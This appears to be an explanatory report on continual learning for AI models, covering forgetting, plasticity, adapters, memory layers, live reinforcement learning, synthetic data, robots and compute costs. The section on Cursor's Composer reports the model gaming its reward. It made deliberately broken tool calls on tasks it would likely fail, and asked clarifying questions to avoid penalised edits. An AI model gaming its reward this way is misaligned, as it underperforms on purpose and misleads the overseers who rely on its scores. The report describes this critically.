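A network with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs. In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2, and training has left both weights at 1. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Each training step changes each weight by half the error times that weight's input.

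| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Old task (correct: 2) | New task (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One step on the new task | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Two steps | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Many steps | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Many steps, alternating between the tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

During training on the new task alone, *w*₂ doesn't change, because its input is 0 and it therefore has no effect on the error. Only *w*₁ changes, and since the old task also uses *w*₁, the old answer ends up twice as large as it should be. The network could do both tasks with *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1, and training finds those weights if it keeps returning to the old task.

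If the new task had used a third weight that the old task ignored, the old answer would not have changed. Most remedies for forgetting either reuse old data or confine new learning to weights that older abilities hardly use.

Forgetting may also be less complete than it looks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models from the Qwen3 family twenty facts in sequence. After later updates, some facts no longer showed up in a model's behaviour but kept part of the probability they had gained when the model learned them. Relearning such a fact might take less training than learning it the first time, though that would need testing.

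### Networks that can no longer learn

Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. A network that has only forgotten a skill can relearn it, but loss of plasticity makes it harder to relearn old skills and to learn new ones.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024) gives the most thorough demonstration. One experiment trained a network on 1,200 images to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, tested it on 200 others, and then repeated the process with a new pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so any decline came from the network. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a linear network, a much simpler kind, and with some settings it did worse.

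In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed every attempt, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

Inside these networks, many units (the simple artificial neurons that the weights connect) had gone dormant or become similar to one another. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training with a slow turnover of the least useful units:

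1. The algorithm keeps a running usefulness score *u* for each unit. At every step, *u* becomes 0.99 × *u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, where *h* is the unit's output and Σ|*w*| is the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At long intervals, it replaces the unit with the lowest score. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512.
3. The new unit gets random incoming weights, so it can respond to something different. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does.
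4. Because the new unit's score also starts at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of steps.

Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of photograph tasks, and the ant kept improving. Penalizing large weights also preserved plasticity in the photograph experiment, but worked less well for the ant.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's page for a podcast interview with them, he says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The Nature experiments don't establish that, because Dohare and colleagues never retested the network on earlier pairs of photographs, and they describe loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting as different problems. The method could plausibly be extended to reduce forgetting,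 since an algorithm that scores units by usefulness could protect the best ones as well as replace the worst. But that would need its own experiments, preferably on language models, which Dohare and colleagues considered too expensive to study systematically.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into each new round, like alternating between the tasks in the two-weight network. A third experiment by Dohare and colleagues in effect tested the most extreme form of replay. An image network started with five categories and received five more at a time until it had 100, training in every round on all the categories so far. By the end, it recognized the oldest categories as well as the newest.

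However, replay didn't preserve plasticity. The network was more accurate than one retrained from scratch until it had learned about 40 categories, but by 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower. Adding continual backpropagation removed this loss, and the network finished with 76% accuracy across all 100 categories. A system that learns for years may therefore need separate protections against forgetting and loss of plasticity.

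Rehearsing everything also takes a lot of computation. Over the 20 rounds, the network processed 10.5 times as many images as it would have if it had trained only on the new categories each time. A developer can rehearse a sample instead, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that the amount to rehearse still grows with the model's experience. Language models go through several kinds of training, so rehearsing general text doesn't necessarily preserve a model's ability to follow instructions. A company adapting someone else's model often can't rehearse everything because it doesn't have the original data.

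### Adapters

The usual kind of adapter, LoRA, leaves a grid of weights *W* as it is. It trains two thin extra grids, *A* and *B*, and adds their product to *W*:

output = (*W* + *BA*) × input

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But the model can still forget while the adapter is in use, because *BA* affects old tasks as well as new ones. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less. A developer can train a separate adapter for each task, but this takes more memory and requires a way to choose the right adapter. Some tasks, such as a discounted refund, may need two.

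*MedKIT* (2026) tested how well models take in new facts from a weekly stream of medical updates. Continued training was the most stable approach. Methods that edit selected weights directly got worse as the updates accumulated, especially on tasks that required combining facts or acting on them. The adapters produced large gains on the updated facts themselves, but these gains shrank steadily as the questions required more generalisation.

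### Updating a few slots in a large memory

Sparse memory finetuning aims to change only the few weights needed to learn a new fact. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which one layer is a table of a million slots, each containing 1,024 trainable numbers. The model uses only a few slots for each token. Training it on a new fact changes 500 slots and no other weights.

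The method chooses slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. Each slot's score is:

(share of the new fact's lookups that use the slot) × log(1,001 / (*n* + 1))

Here *n* is how many of 1,000 batches of general text used the slot. If all 1,000 did, the slot probably handles something general such as grammar, and the logarithm is zero, so the slot doesn't change. If 9 did, the multiplier is 4.6, and if none did, it is 6.9.

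In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from several paraphrases of each. Lin and colleagues then measured how far its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

| Method | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

Sparse memory finetuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. This is good evidence that confining an update to a few well-chosen weights reduces forgetting. However, the ordinary model seems to have initially scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on the general questions, so it had little knowledge to lose. The other methods also forgot less with a gentler training algorithm, but they learned less too.

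Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the natural solution today for facts like these is to look them up in a data store. They hope their method will help agents get better at coding, where it is hard to know what to look up, but they did not test it on any skills.

Most existing models have no memory table, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models. It reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights taught the model little and severely damaged its performance on school maths problems.

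### Models that write their own training notes

Even without forgetting, a model may learn little from raw text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a short passage, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% before training to only 33.5% after.

Their method, SEAL, has the model write its own training notes, such as a list of things that follow from the passage. Reinforcement learning then improves the notes:

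1. The model writes five sets of notes on a passage.
2. For each set, a temporary copy of the model trains an adapter on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains to write notes like the ones that produced the best answers.

Accuracy was 39.7% with the model's first notes and 47.0% after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. But the instructions given to the model mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, accuracy was 49.4% before reinforcement learning and 55.6% after it.

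These figures measure how well the model learned new facts, with a separate copy of the model for each passage. In another test, a single model learned from eight passages in a row, and its accuracy on the earlier ones declined gradually without collapsing. SEAL includes nothing to prevent this forgetting. It also needs questions with known answers to judge the notes, and a customer's correction doesn't include them.

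Zweiger and colleagues also used test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a single problem's examples and altered versions of them, gives an answer and then discards the changes to its weights. Discarding the changes prevents lasting forgetting, but it also means that nothing carries over to the next problem, so this isn't continual learning.

One experiment tested a skill, solving abstract puzzles from the first ARC benchmark, with a model of 1 billion parameters. With the examples only in its context window, the model solved none of eight puzzles. When it trained on the examples with settings it chose itself, 20% of its attempts succeeded, rising to 72.5% after reinforcement learning taught it to choose better settings. With settings designed by people, it solved all eight, but only because the researchers had picked puzzles the model could solve with those settings. Training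 on a few examples can therefore work where reading them doesn't, but eight selected puzzles aren't enough to estimate how often.

### Titans and Nested Learning

Google's Titans, first published in December 2024, changes some of a model's weights during normal operation. Transformer describes Titans as a small memory network that runs beside a larger, frozen model and updates itself whenever something surprising happens. The memory learns to produce the value *v* for a key *k*, with an error of ‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖², where *M*(*k*) is its output. The weight change grows with the gradient of this error, so an accurate output barely changes the weights. The largest Titans model originally tested had 760 million parameters.

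Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) take this further in *Nested Learning*. In an ordinary language model, attention uses the keys and values in the context window to respond to every new token, while the rest of the model never changes after training. Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at rates in between, for example after every 512 or 2,000 tokens. The faster blocks adapt quickly but don't keep information for long. They can partly recover lost information from the slower blocks, which keep it longer.

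To test the slower blocks, the researchers converted Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In three tests, the models had to sort text into a growing list of categories, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers, so accuracy depended on both learning new categories and keeping old ones. The converted models were more accurate than the same models relying on their context windows and than two established continual-learning methods.

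A translation test comes closer to measuring a new skill. Models studied Manchu and then Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, from material in their context, then translated both into English. An ordinary model did far worse this way than when it studied each language separately. A version with three extra levels of memory almost closed the gap.

When Behrouz and colleagues trained models from scratch and tested them on finding one of several similar items in 16,000 tokens of text, the full version of Hope, which replaces attention, scored only 14.8%. An ordinary model scored 61.4%, and a version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%. So the new memory seems more promising as an addition to the context window than as a replacement for it.

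Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough, that the idea already existed, and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". With Nested Learning, people still had to supply neatly prepared data, whereas he thinks a system with human-level learning would collect its own data and work out what problem it was solving. He also said it is hard to tell which part of a model caused a mistake when several parts learn at once.

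Liu is right that the experiments don't address those problems. "A little bit" may understate the translation result, but that test involved only two languages. When an investor asked how far the work had brought the field towards continual learning, Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

### Larger tests in late 2026

Some newer experiments use far more data. *Thomson* (2026) continued a model's training on 20 billion to 200 billion tokens and then blended the new weights with the old ones in various proportions. After the usual final stage of training, a blended model did better in both the target subject and general ability than one that had skipped the extra tokens. Using LoRA, lower learning rates or shorter training instead of blending improved neither.

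It isn't obvious why blending should work, since averaging the two-weight network's weights from before and after the new task would leave both answers wrong by 1. Large networks evidently have more capacity to combine old and new abilities. But *Thomson* tests only one big update, and blending may not keep working over a hundred updates.

*Cortex* (2026), which moves material from the context window into the weights, found that very small updates were enough for the sequence of tasks it tested, and that training more weights didn't consistently help. This is consistent with *Thomson*, because learning a whole subject probably takes a larger change than learning from a few tasks.

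*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained several models on newer text in chronological order and compared each with its original on thirteen general tests. Each model's average score stayed within 0.01 of the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Losses were larger on one test of common-sense questions, mostly in the family of models that had gained the most knowledge of recent events. The comparison used the best version of each model, so a less careful training run could do more damage.

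The results for new skills are encouraging too. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) taught models that handle images as well as text to read clocks, count objects and solve jigsaws. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with its own method, ReDraft:

| Model size | Method | Average on new skills | Average on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| 3 billion | ReDraft | 62.9 | 75.3 |
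| 7 billion | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.5 | 31.6 |
| 7 billion | ReDraft | 68.6 | 78.4 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the larger model forgot much more than the smaller one, so a larger model doesn't necessarily keep its old abilities better. ReDraft prevented nearly all of the forgetting in the smaller model. When that model learned the three skills one after another instead of together, it still kept its original abilities, but its average score on the new skills was only 53.4.

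The best training method may also depend on the material. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, although unreliable rewards could disrupt it. In *MedKIT*, reinforcement learning produced smaller gains than ordinary adapter training.

### Hundreds of updates

Very long sequences of updates are still a weakness. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets a model learn without changing the file its developer ships, by keeping every weight within narrow limits. After four updates, the model retained 31% of its recall on the first task. Each update also had 82.5% as much capacity for new learning as the one before, so twelve updates would use up 90% of the total. These results are specific to this method, and other methods may run out of capacity more slowly or not at all.

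Even a very small loss from each update could matter if the losses built up. If a coding assistant updated its weights every night and each update removed 0.1% of its remaining ability at database queries, it would have about 69% of that ability left after a year. Few tests could detect the loss from a single night. The damage might level off, but eight or even twenty updates are too few to show whether it does.

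As of December 2026, no published experiment had put a frontier-sized model through hundreds of updates and shown that its general abilities survived. The largest Hope model had 8 billion parameters, while Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A convincing test would track old knowledge, new facts and new skills throughout the updates, and check that the model kept its safety training. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer are probably the nearest commercial example, but Composer is a programming model, so its customers might never notice if it got worse at unrelated tasks such as writing French.

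## Why ongoing learning needs new data and contact with the environment

Even a model that could keep working through hundreds of weight updates would need new data to learn from. Sutton, Javed and others think most of that data has to come from the system's own experience in use. They argue that the world is too large and changeable for any model to store, and that a system can discover some facts only by acting. People also can't easily collect corrections for mistakes a system hasn't made yet. Many developers, however, expect simulated practice to supply much of what live experience would.

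### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton start from what they call the big world hypothesis. In a notice for a talk by Javed, the Alberta AI institute Amii (2023) describes it as the claim that for many problems the world is "multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent". If the agent can't store the best action for every situation, it has to approximate.

An approximation can go out of date even if the world's rules never change. Suppose the correct answer is always *x*², but the agent can only multiply *x* by a single weight. If *x* is 1 for a month and then 3 for a month, the fixed weight with the smallest average squared error is 2.8. With that weight, the agent answers 2.8 in the first month, when the correct answer is 1, and 8.4 in the second, when it is 9. An agent that keeps adjusting can use a weight of 1 in the first month and 3 in the second, and get nearly everything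 right.

A larger agent could store the rule *x*² and stop adjusting, but Javed and Sutton expect that AI systems often won't be large enough for the problems people give them, even if computing power keeps growing exponentially. One reason, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts, is that more computing power also lets a system sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the idea so that an agent of any size is smaller than its world.

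The hypothesis is hard to deny for the world as a whole, which includes billions of people who keep changing their minds. But a job usually involves only a small part of it. An accountant's part changes mostly when tax law or a client's business changes, and a model with frozen weights can be given the new law in its context window. The hypothesis implies that some part of the system has to keep adjusting, but not necessarily the weights.

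### Facts that appear only when a system acts

A coding assistant can read every manual for a programming language without learning whether a particular function crashes on a particular company's server. To find out, the assistant or someone else has to run the function there. Similarly, a customer's reaction to a new checkout page doesn't exist until the customer sees the page.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the best-known version of this argument. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. In their example, a model trained on expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. People got past Newton by running experiments, and reading more of the old answers would not have been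 enough.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that have one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, rather than the separate conversations chatbots have. The agents would also interact with their environment through software, sensors and laboratory equipment. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and exercise for a year and adjust its advice based on the results.

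Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using software that checks each step. This is strong evidence that practice can take a system beyond the examples people give it, but weaker evidence for learning in deployment, because AlphaProof practised on a computer, without customers or a physical world. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within the context window as learning from experience, so their argument doesn't require the weights to change after release.

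Corrections can also become outdated because a system's mistakes change as it learns. Suppose the company that stores prices in cents trains its assistant to stop writing dollars. The new version might start converting prices twice, so that $5 becomes 50,000 cents. Last month's records contain hundreds of corrections for the old error and none for this one. The company can write tests for the mistakes it foresees, but the rest will appear only when the new version is in use.

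### Oak Lab's programme

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to pursue these ideas at Oak Lab. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that people shouldn't need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*, the lab wants an agent that learns from each moment of experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data, and eventually does so on 20 watts.

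Live experience is full of coincidences, and the lab argues in its first research post that ordinary training learns them. For example, the assistant's pricing errors might seem to depend both on whether the file belongs to the checkout system and on whether it is morning. Only the file matters, but ordinary training adjusts the weights for both after each error. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, gives every weight its own learning rate. The rate rises when a weight's recent adjustments keep going in the same direction, as they would for the file, and falls when they cancel out, as they would for the time of day.

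The Next Web reports that in the lab's own tests, NetworkIDBD, a version for neural networks, learned the real pattern in noisy data where ordinary training failed to. This addresses a real weakness, but it is still far from a general agent that learns continually, which nobody has built.

The decision not to replay data may also limit how much a system learns from its experience. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that updates agents' weights while they are in use and stores past attempts to train on them more than once. Replay was critical to how much the agents learned from a given amount of experience. On the one adversarial task tested, weight updates also carried over better to later work than learning in the context window, and caused less forgetting. Oak Lab could answer that replay compensates for inefficient training methods, which it hopes to replace. A direct comparison on the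 same stream of data would be a fair test of that.

### Simulated environments and synthetic data

Most developers get extra experience for their models by building training environments and generating synthetic data. A training environment is software in which a model can attempt tasks and receive a score, such as a copy of a codebase with a broken function and a set of tests. Synthetic data is training material generated by a model or another program. Both are attractive partly because the supply of human writing is limited. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data* cites an Epoch AI projection that developers will have used all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032.

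Sutton calls the turn to synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that nobody can synthesise other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" compared with the real one. Someone also has to choose what to generate, so human judgement limits what the model can learn. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton warned AI researchers against relying on that judgement.

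Some research supports the worry. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, an effect called model collapse. But Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that models collapse when developers replace human data with synthetic data, but not when they add synthetic data to the human data they already have. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion tokens.

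The best reply to Sutton is that a simulation only has to reproduce the parts of the world that matter for a skill. A flight simulator leaves out nearly everything else and still prepares pilots for an engine failure. In mathematics and programming, a computer can also check the answers, which keeps false examples out of the training data. The Next Web also says Sutton's objection is weakest in those fields. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs, for example, came from software.

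Silver and Sutton also object that a strong system soon outgrows static synthetic data. This objection applies more to a fixed collection of text than to an environment that responds to what the current model does. Silver now runs a company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose system will learn "in a world built to teach it", according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor and the phrase is its own, but it suggests that Silver is less opposed to artificial worlds than Sutton is.

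People are much harder to simulate than computers. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics are ruining the reader's life. A model asked to comment on it gave a balanced answer, as a helpful assistant would. When it was told more carefully how to behave like a person, it took a side. The improvement is encouraging, but whoever writes such instructions needs to know how real users behave.

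Better generalisation could also reduce the need for live experience. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different models converge on the same representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, a system trained in enough varied simulations should handle the real world without further training. Neither hypothesis has been proved, and they may hold for different problems. A model can learn physics once because it is the same everywhere, but even a perfect reasoner has to look up or ask about arbitrary choices, such as a company's decision to store prices in cents.

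### What makes experience usable

To train on a record of what happened, a developer needs some measure of whether the result was good, and most conversations end without one. A user who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's view that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own outputs. If he is right, the measure has to come from outside the model.

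Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake has better information about the recipe than an expert who has only read it. For a student learning Spanish, the reward could be exam results. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine such signals to suit each user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could then correct the network. This would help if a signal were badly chosen, but a system can learn to manipulate the user's satisfaction too.

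Training also has to give credit to the right step. Suppose the assistant takes 40 steps to change the checkout code, one step is wrong, and the customer rejects the result. A simple method makes all 40 steps less likely, including the 39 good ones. Over many attempts at the same task, the penalties on good steps are offset because those steps also appear in attempts that succeed. Developers can get those attempts by running a simulated task sixteen times, but a customer normally wants the job done once.

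Some feedback is wrong or applies only to the customer who gave it. One customer may insist on dollars because their company uses dollars, another may be mistaken, and a third may be trying to corrupt the model. So a developer has to filter the data before training on it, and strict filtering can remove the rare cases the model would have learned the most from.

Consent is also a problem, because a customer who lets an assistant read its code to fix a bug hasn't necessarily agreed to let the developer train a shared model on it. Consent matters more for training than for stored notes, because anyone can delete a note but nobody has a reliable way to remove one customer's influence from a large model's weights. Asking permission also changes which data the model learns from. If banks and hospitals refuse, the model learns mostly from customers with less sensitive data, and may improve least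 at the work that banks and hospitals do. Learning from each moment without storing it, as Oak Lab proposes, would avoid keeping a database of customers' work, but the weights could still retain some of it.

### Composer's training on live use

Cursor's Composer is the best-documented commercial case. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

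1. Customers use the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to catch any serious decline.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

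The short cycle means that nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is training, so the feedback concerns its current mistakes. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a very large batch. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
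| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, but they come from real customers, and a company could repeat the process many times. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users or updates the figures are based on, or how uncertain they are. The measures are also imperfect. A function that wrongly writes prices in dollars might count as a success because it stays in the codebase for months without anyone noticing the error. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is too early to reflect a bug that appears at the end of the financial year.

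Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Training penalised failed attempts but not these broken calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

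Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live use, because real customers complain, whereas in simulation it can raise the score without anyone noticing. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but in both of their examples the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor found the second case through its own monitoring, so customer complaints may not be enough to protect a system with fewer engineers watching it.

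This kind of training teaches common habits better than facts specific to one company. One company's correction about using cents is a tiny part of billions of tokens, and data from other customers who use dollars trains the model in the opposite direction. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organisations, which would avoid that conflict but leave each version with much less data.

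Live training has not replaced simulation. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments have worked very well, and that the user is the hardest part to simulate. Cursor credits its next model, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. It built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same open model it used for Composer 2. If Cursor started again from the original weights, any lessons from live use were lost unless Cursor trained them in again.

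### How much experience people and models need

At Epoch AI's rate of 35 million tokens a year, a person reads and thinks about 700 million tokens in 20 years. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens uses about 14,000 times as many. There is a similar gap in the amount of practice. A mathematician who wrote ten proofs a day for 50 years would produce about 180,000, while AlphaProof generated more than 500 times that number.

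Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to the models. Counting tokens leaves out everything a person sees, hears and touches, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain. Sutton estimates that language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence. The model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text, and no 20-year-old knows all of those.

A more useful comparison for learning on the job starts after training, when a person and a model face the same new task. How much data the model needs then depends heavily on how it learns. With its reasoning kept in context, GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as people took. A coding assistant can likewise follow a rule about cents after reading it once. But a model needs far more data when the lesson has to go into its weights. Each Composer update uses "billions" of tokens, and even two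 billion would take a person about 57 years to get through.

Current models seem to learn quickly in context and slowly in their weights. Part of the reason is that Composer is updated to make small improvements that suit thousands of customers, which is harder than teaching one fact to one person. A fairer test would give a new programmer and a weight-updating model the same month of corrections at one company.

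### Robots and the speed of the physical world

Text-based systems can get a lot of experience quickly because thousands of customers use them at once and computers respond in seconds. A robot takes an hour to collect an hour of experience, and may break something in the process. Sequoia Capital's *The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Data in AI* quotes Nvidia's Jim Fan, who calls collecting data with real robots "burning human fuel". He says that synthetic data lets Nvidia train its robotics model 10,000 times faster than real time, which works out to more than a year of practice per hour of computing.

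Robots run into difficulty when they leave the simulator. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays old video games by moving a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. The system costs less than $1,000 and ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. The robot could learn directly from playing, but its performance dropped significantly when conditions differed even slightly between learning and use. Atari games are simple by the standards of robot tasks, so this is good evidence that small physical differences matter, although the researchers already favoured learning on the device.

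A common remedy is to vary friction, weight and lighting in the simulator, so that the real world looks like one more variation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes this and two alternatives, learning on the hardware and learning only from recordings. Learning from recordings is safe, but the robot may get into situations that the recordings hardly cover.

A robot trained in simulation can initially get worse when it continues learning in the real world. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a "downward spiral". Many of these robots have a critic, a component that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. A critic trained on a simulated floor may overestimate the reward from long strides on a slippery one. Further training then makes the robot take long strides more often, which puts it in positions where the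 critic's estimates are even less accurate.

The robot may also have no reward to learn from. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) studies robots that must adapt to rocky ground or a heavier load using only their sensor data. A simulator can supply a score after every step because the position of every object is known. In a warehouse, someone has to either watch the robot or build a way to measure its success.

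Silver and Sutton see a possible benefit in the slowness of the physical world. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that take time, and they think such delays may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. This limit would be much weaker in programming or mathematics, where a system can do most of its experiments on a computer.

### Whether a thousand copies learn a thousand times as much

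People can't copy what they have learned into one another's brains, but a developer can collect the experience of a thousand copies of a model and train one set of weights on all of it. Total experience grows a thousandfold, but how much the model learns depends on how much the copies' experiences overlap.

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argued that the returns from adding copies will probably diminish. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would be unlikely to see anything important that the others had missed. He suggested the gains might follow a power law, in which each equal improvement takes many times more copies than the last.

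A simple calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose each copy does one job. The table gives the chance that at least one copy meets a problem of a given rarity:

| Copies | Once in 10 jobs | Once in 1,000 jobs | Once in 1,000,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

If almost everything worth knowing about consulting comes up at least once in a thousand jobs, the second million copies add very little. But even the millionth copy could contribute something valuable in fields where rare problems matter a great deal, which may include medicine and scientific research. However, meeting a problem once may not be enough to learn from it, particularly with methods that need hundreds of examples.

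Overlap also limits what copies can learn about common problems. If a thousand copies independently estimate the same thing, such as how often customers dislike a certain kind of edit, averaging their estimates reduces random error only by a factor of about 32, the square root of a thousand. But copies with the same weights aren't fully independent. They tend to try the same approaches and make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore less than a thousand people would.

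Patel doesn't expect the first company with some form of continual learning to pull far ahead of its rivals. He thinks progress will come in stages that other companies can soon copy. Exclusive customer data would be harder to copy than a method, but diminishing returns would limit the advantage, since a competitor with a tenth as many customers would still see most of the common problems.

Some experience can't be collected in parallel. A thousand copies of a system working for one day produce nearly three years of records, but those records can't show whether code written that day will still be easy to maintain a year later.

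## Hardware and energy needed for ongoing learning

Collecting experience from a thousand copies of a model is useful only if the developer can afford to train on it. The cost depends mainly on how much of that experience goes into training, how much extra practice the model does, and whether all its users share the same weights. The leading developers don't publish these figures, but we can estimate the rough scale with an invented example that uses round numbers, then check it against measurements from open models.

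### One model, one day

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, and it now processes 100 billion tokens a day for customers. Serving takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²² FLOP a day. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so training once on the same tokens adds 6 × 10²² FLOP a day.

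Suppose also that an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, achieves 40% of that in practice, and uses 1.4 kW, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. It then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and dividing by that figure gives the number of accelerators:

| Daily work | FLOP | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 580 | 0.8 MW |
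| One learning pass over those tokens | 6 × 10²² | 1,700 | 2.4 MW |
| Generating a trillion practice tokens and training on them | 8 × 10²³ | 23,000 | 32 MW |

The last row assumes ten practice tokens for every token served, as when a model attempts a customer's task several more times in a simulator. Practice then takes 13 times as much compute as the learning pass. It would use as much compute as the model's original training every 15 days, compared with every 200 days for the learning pass.

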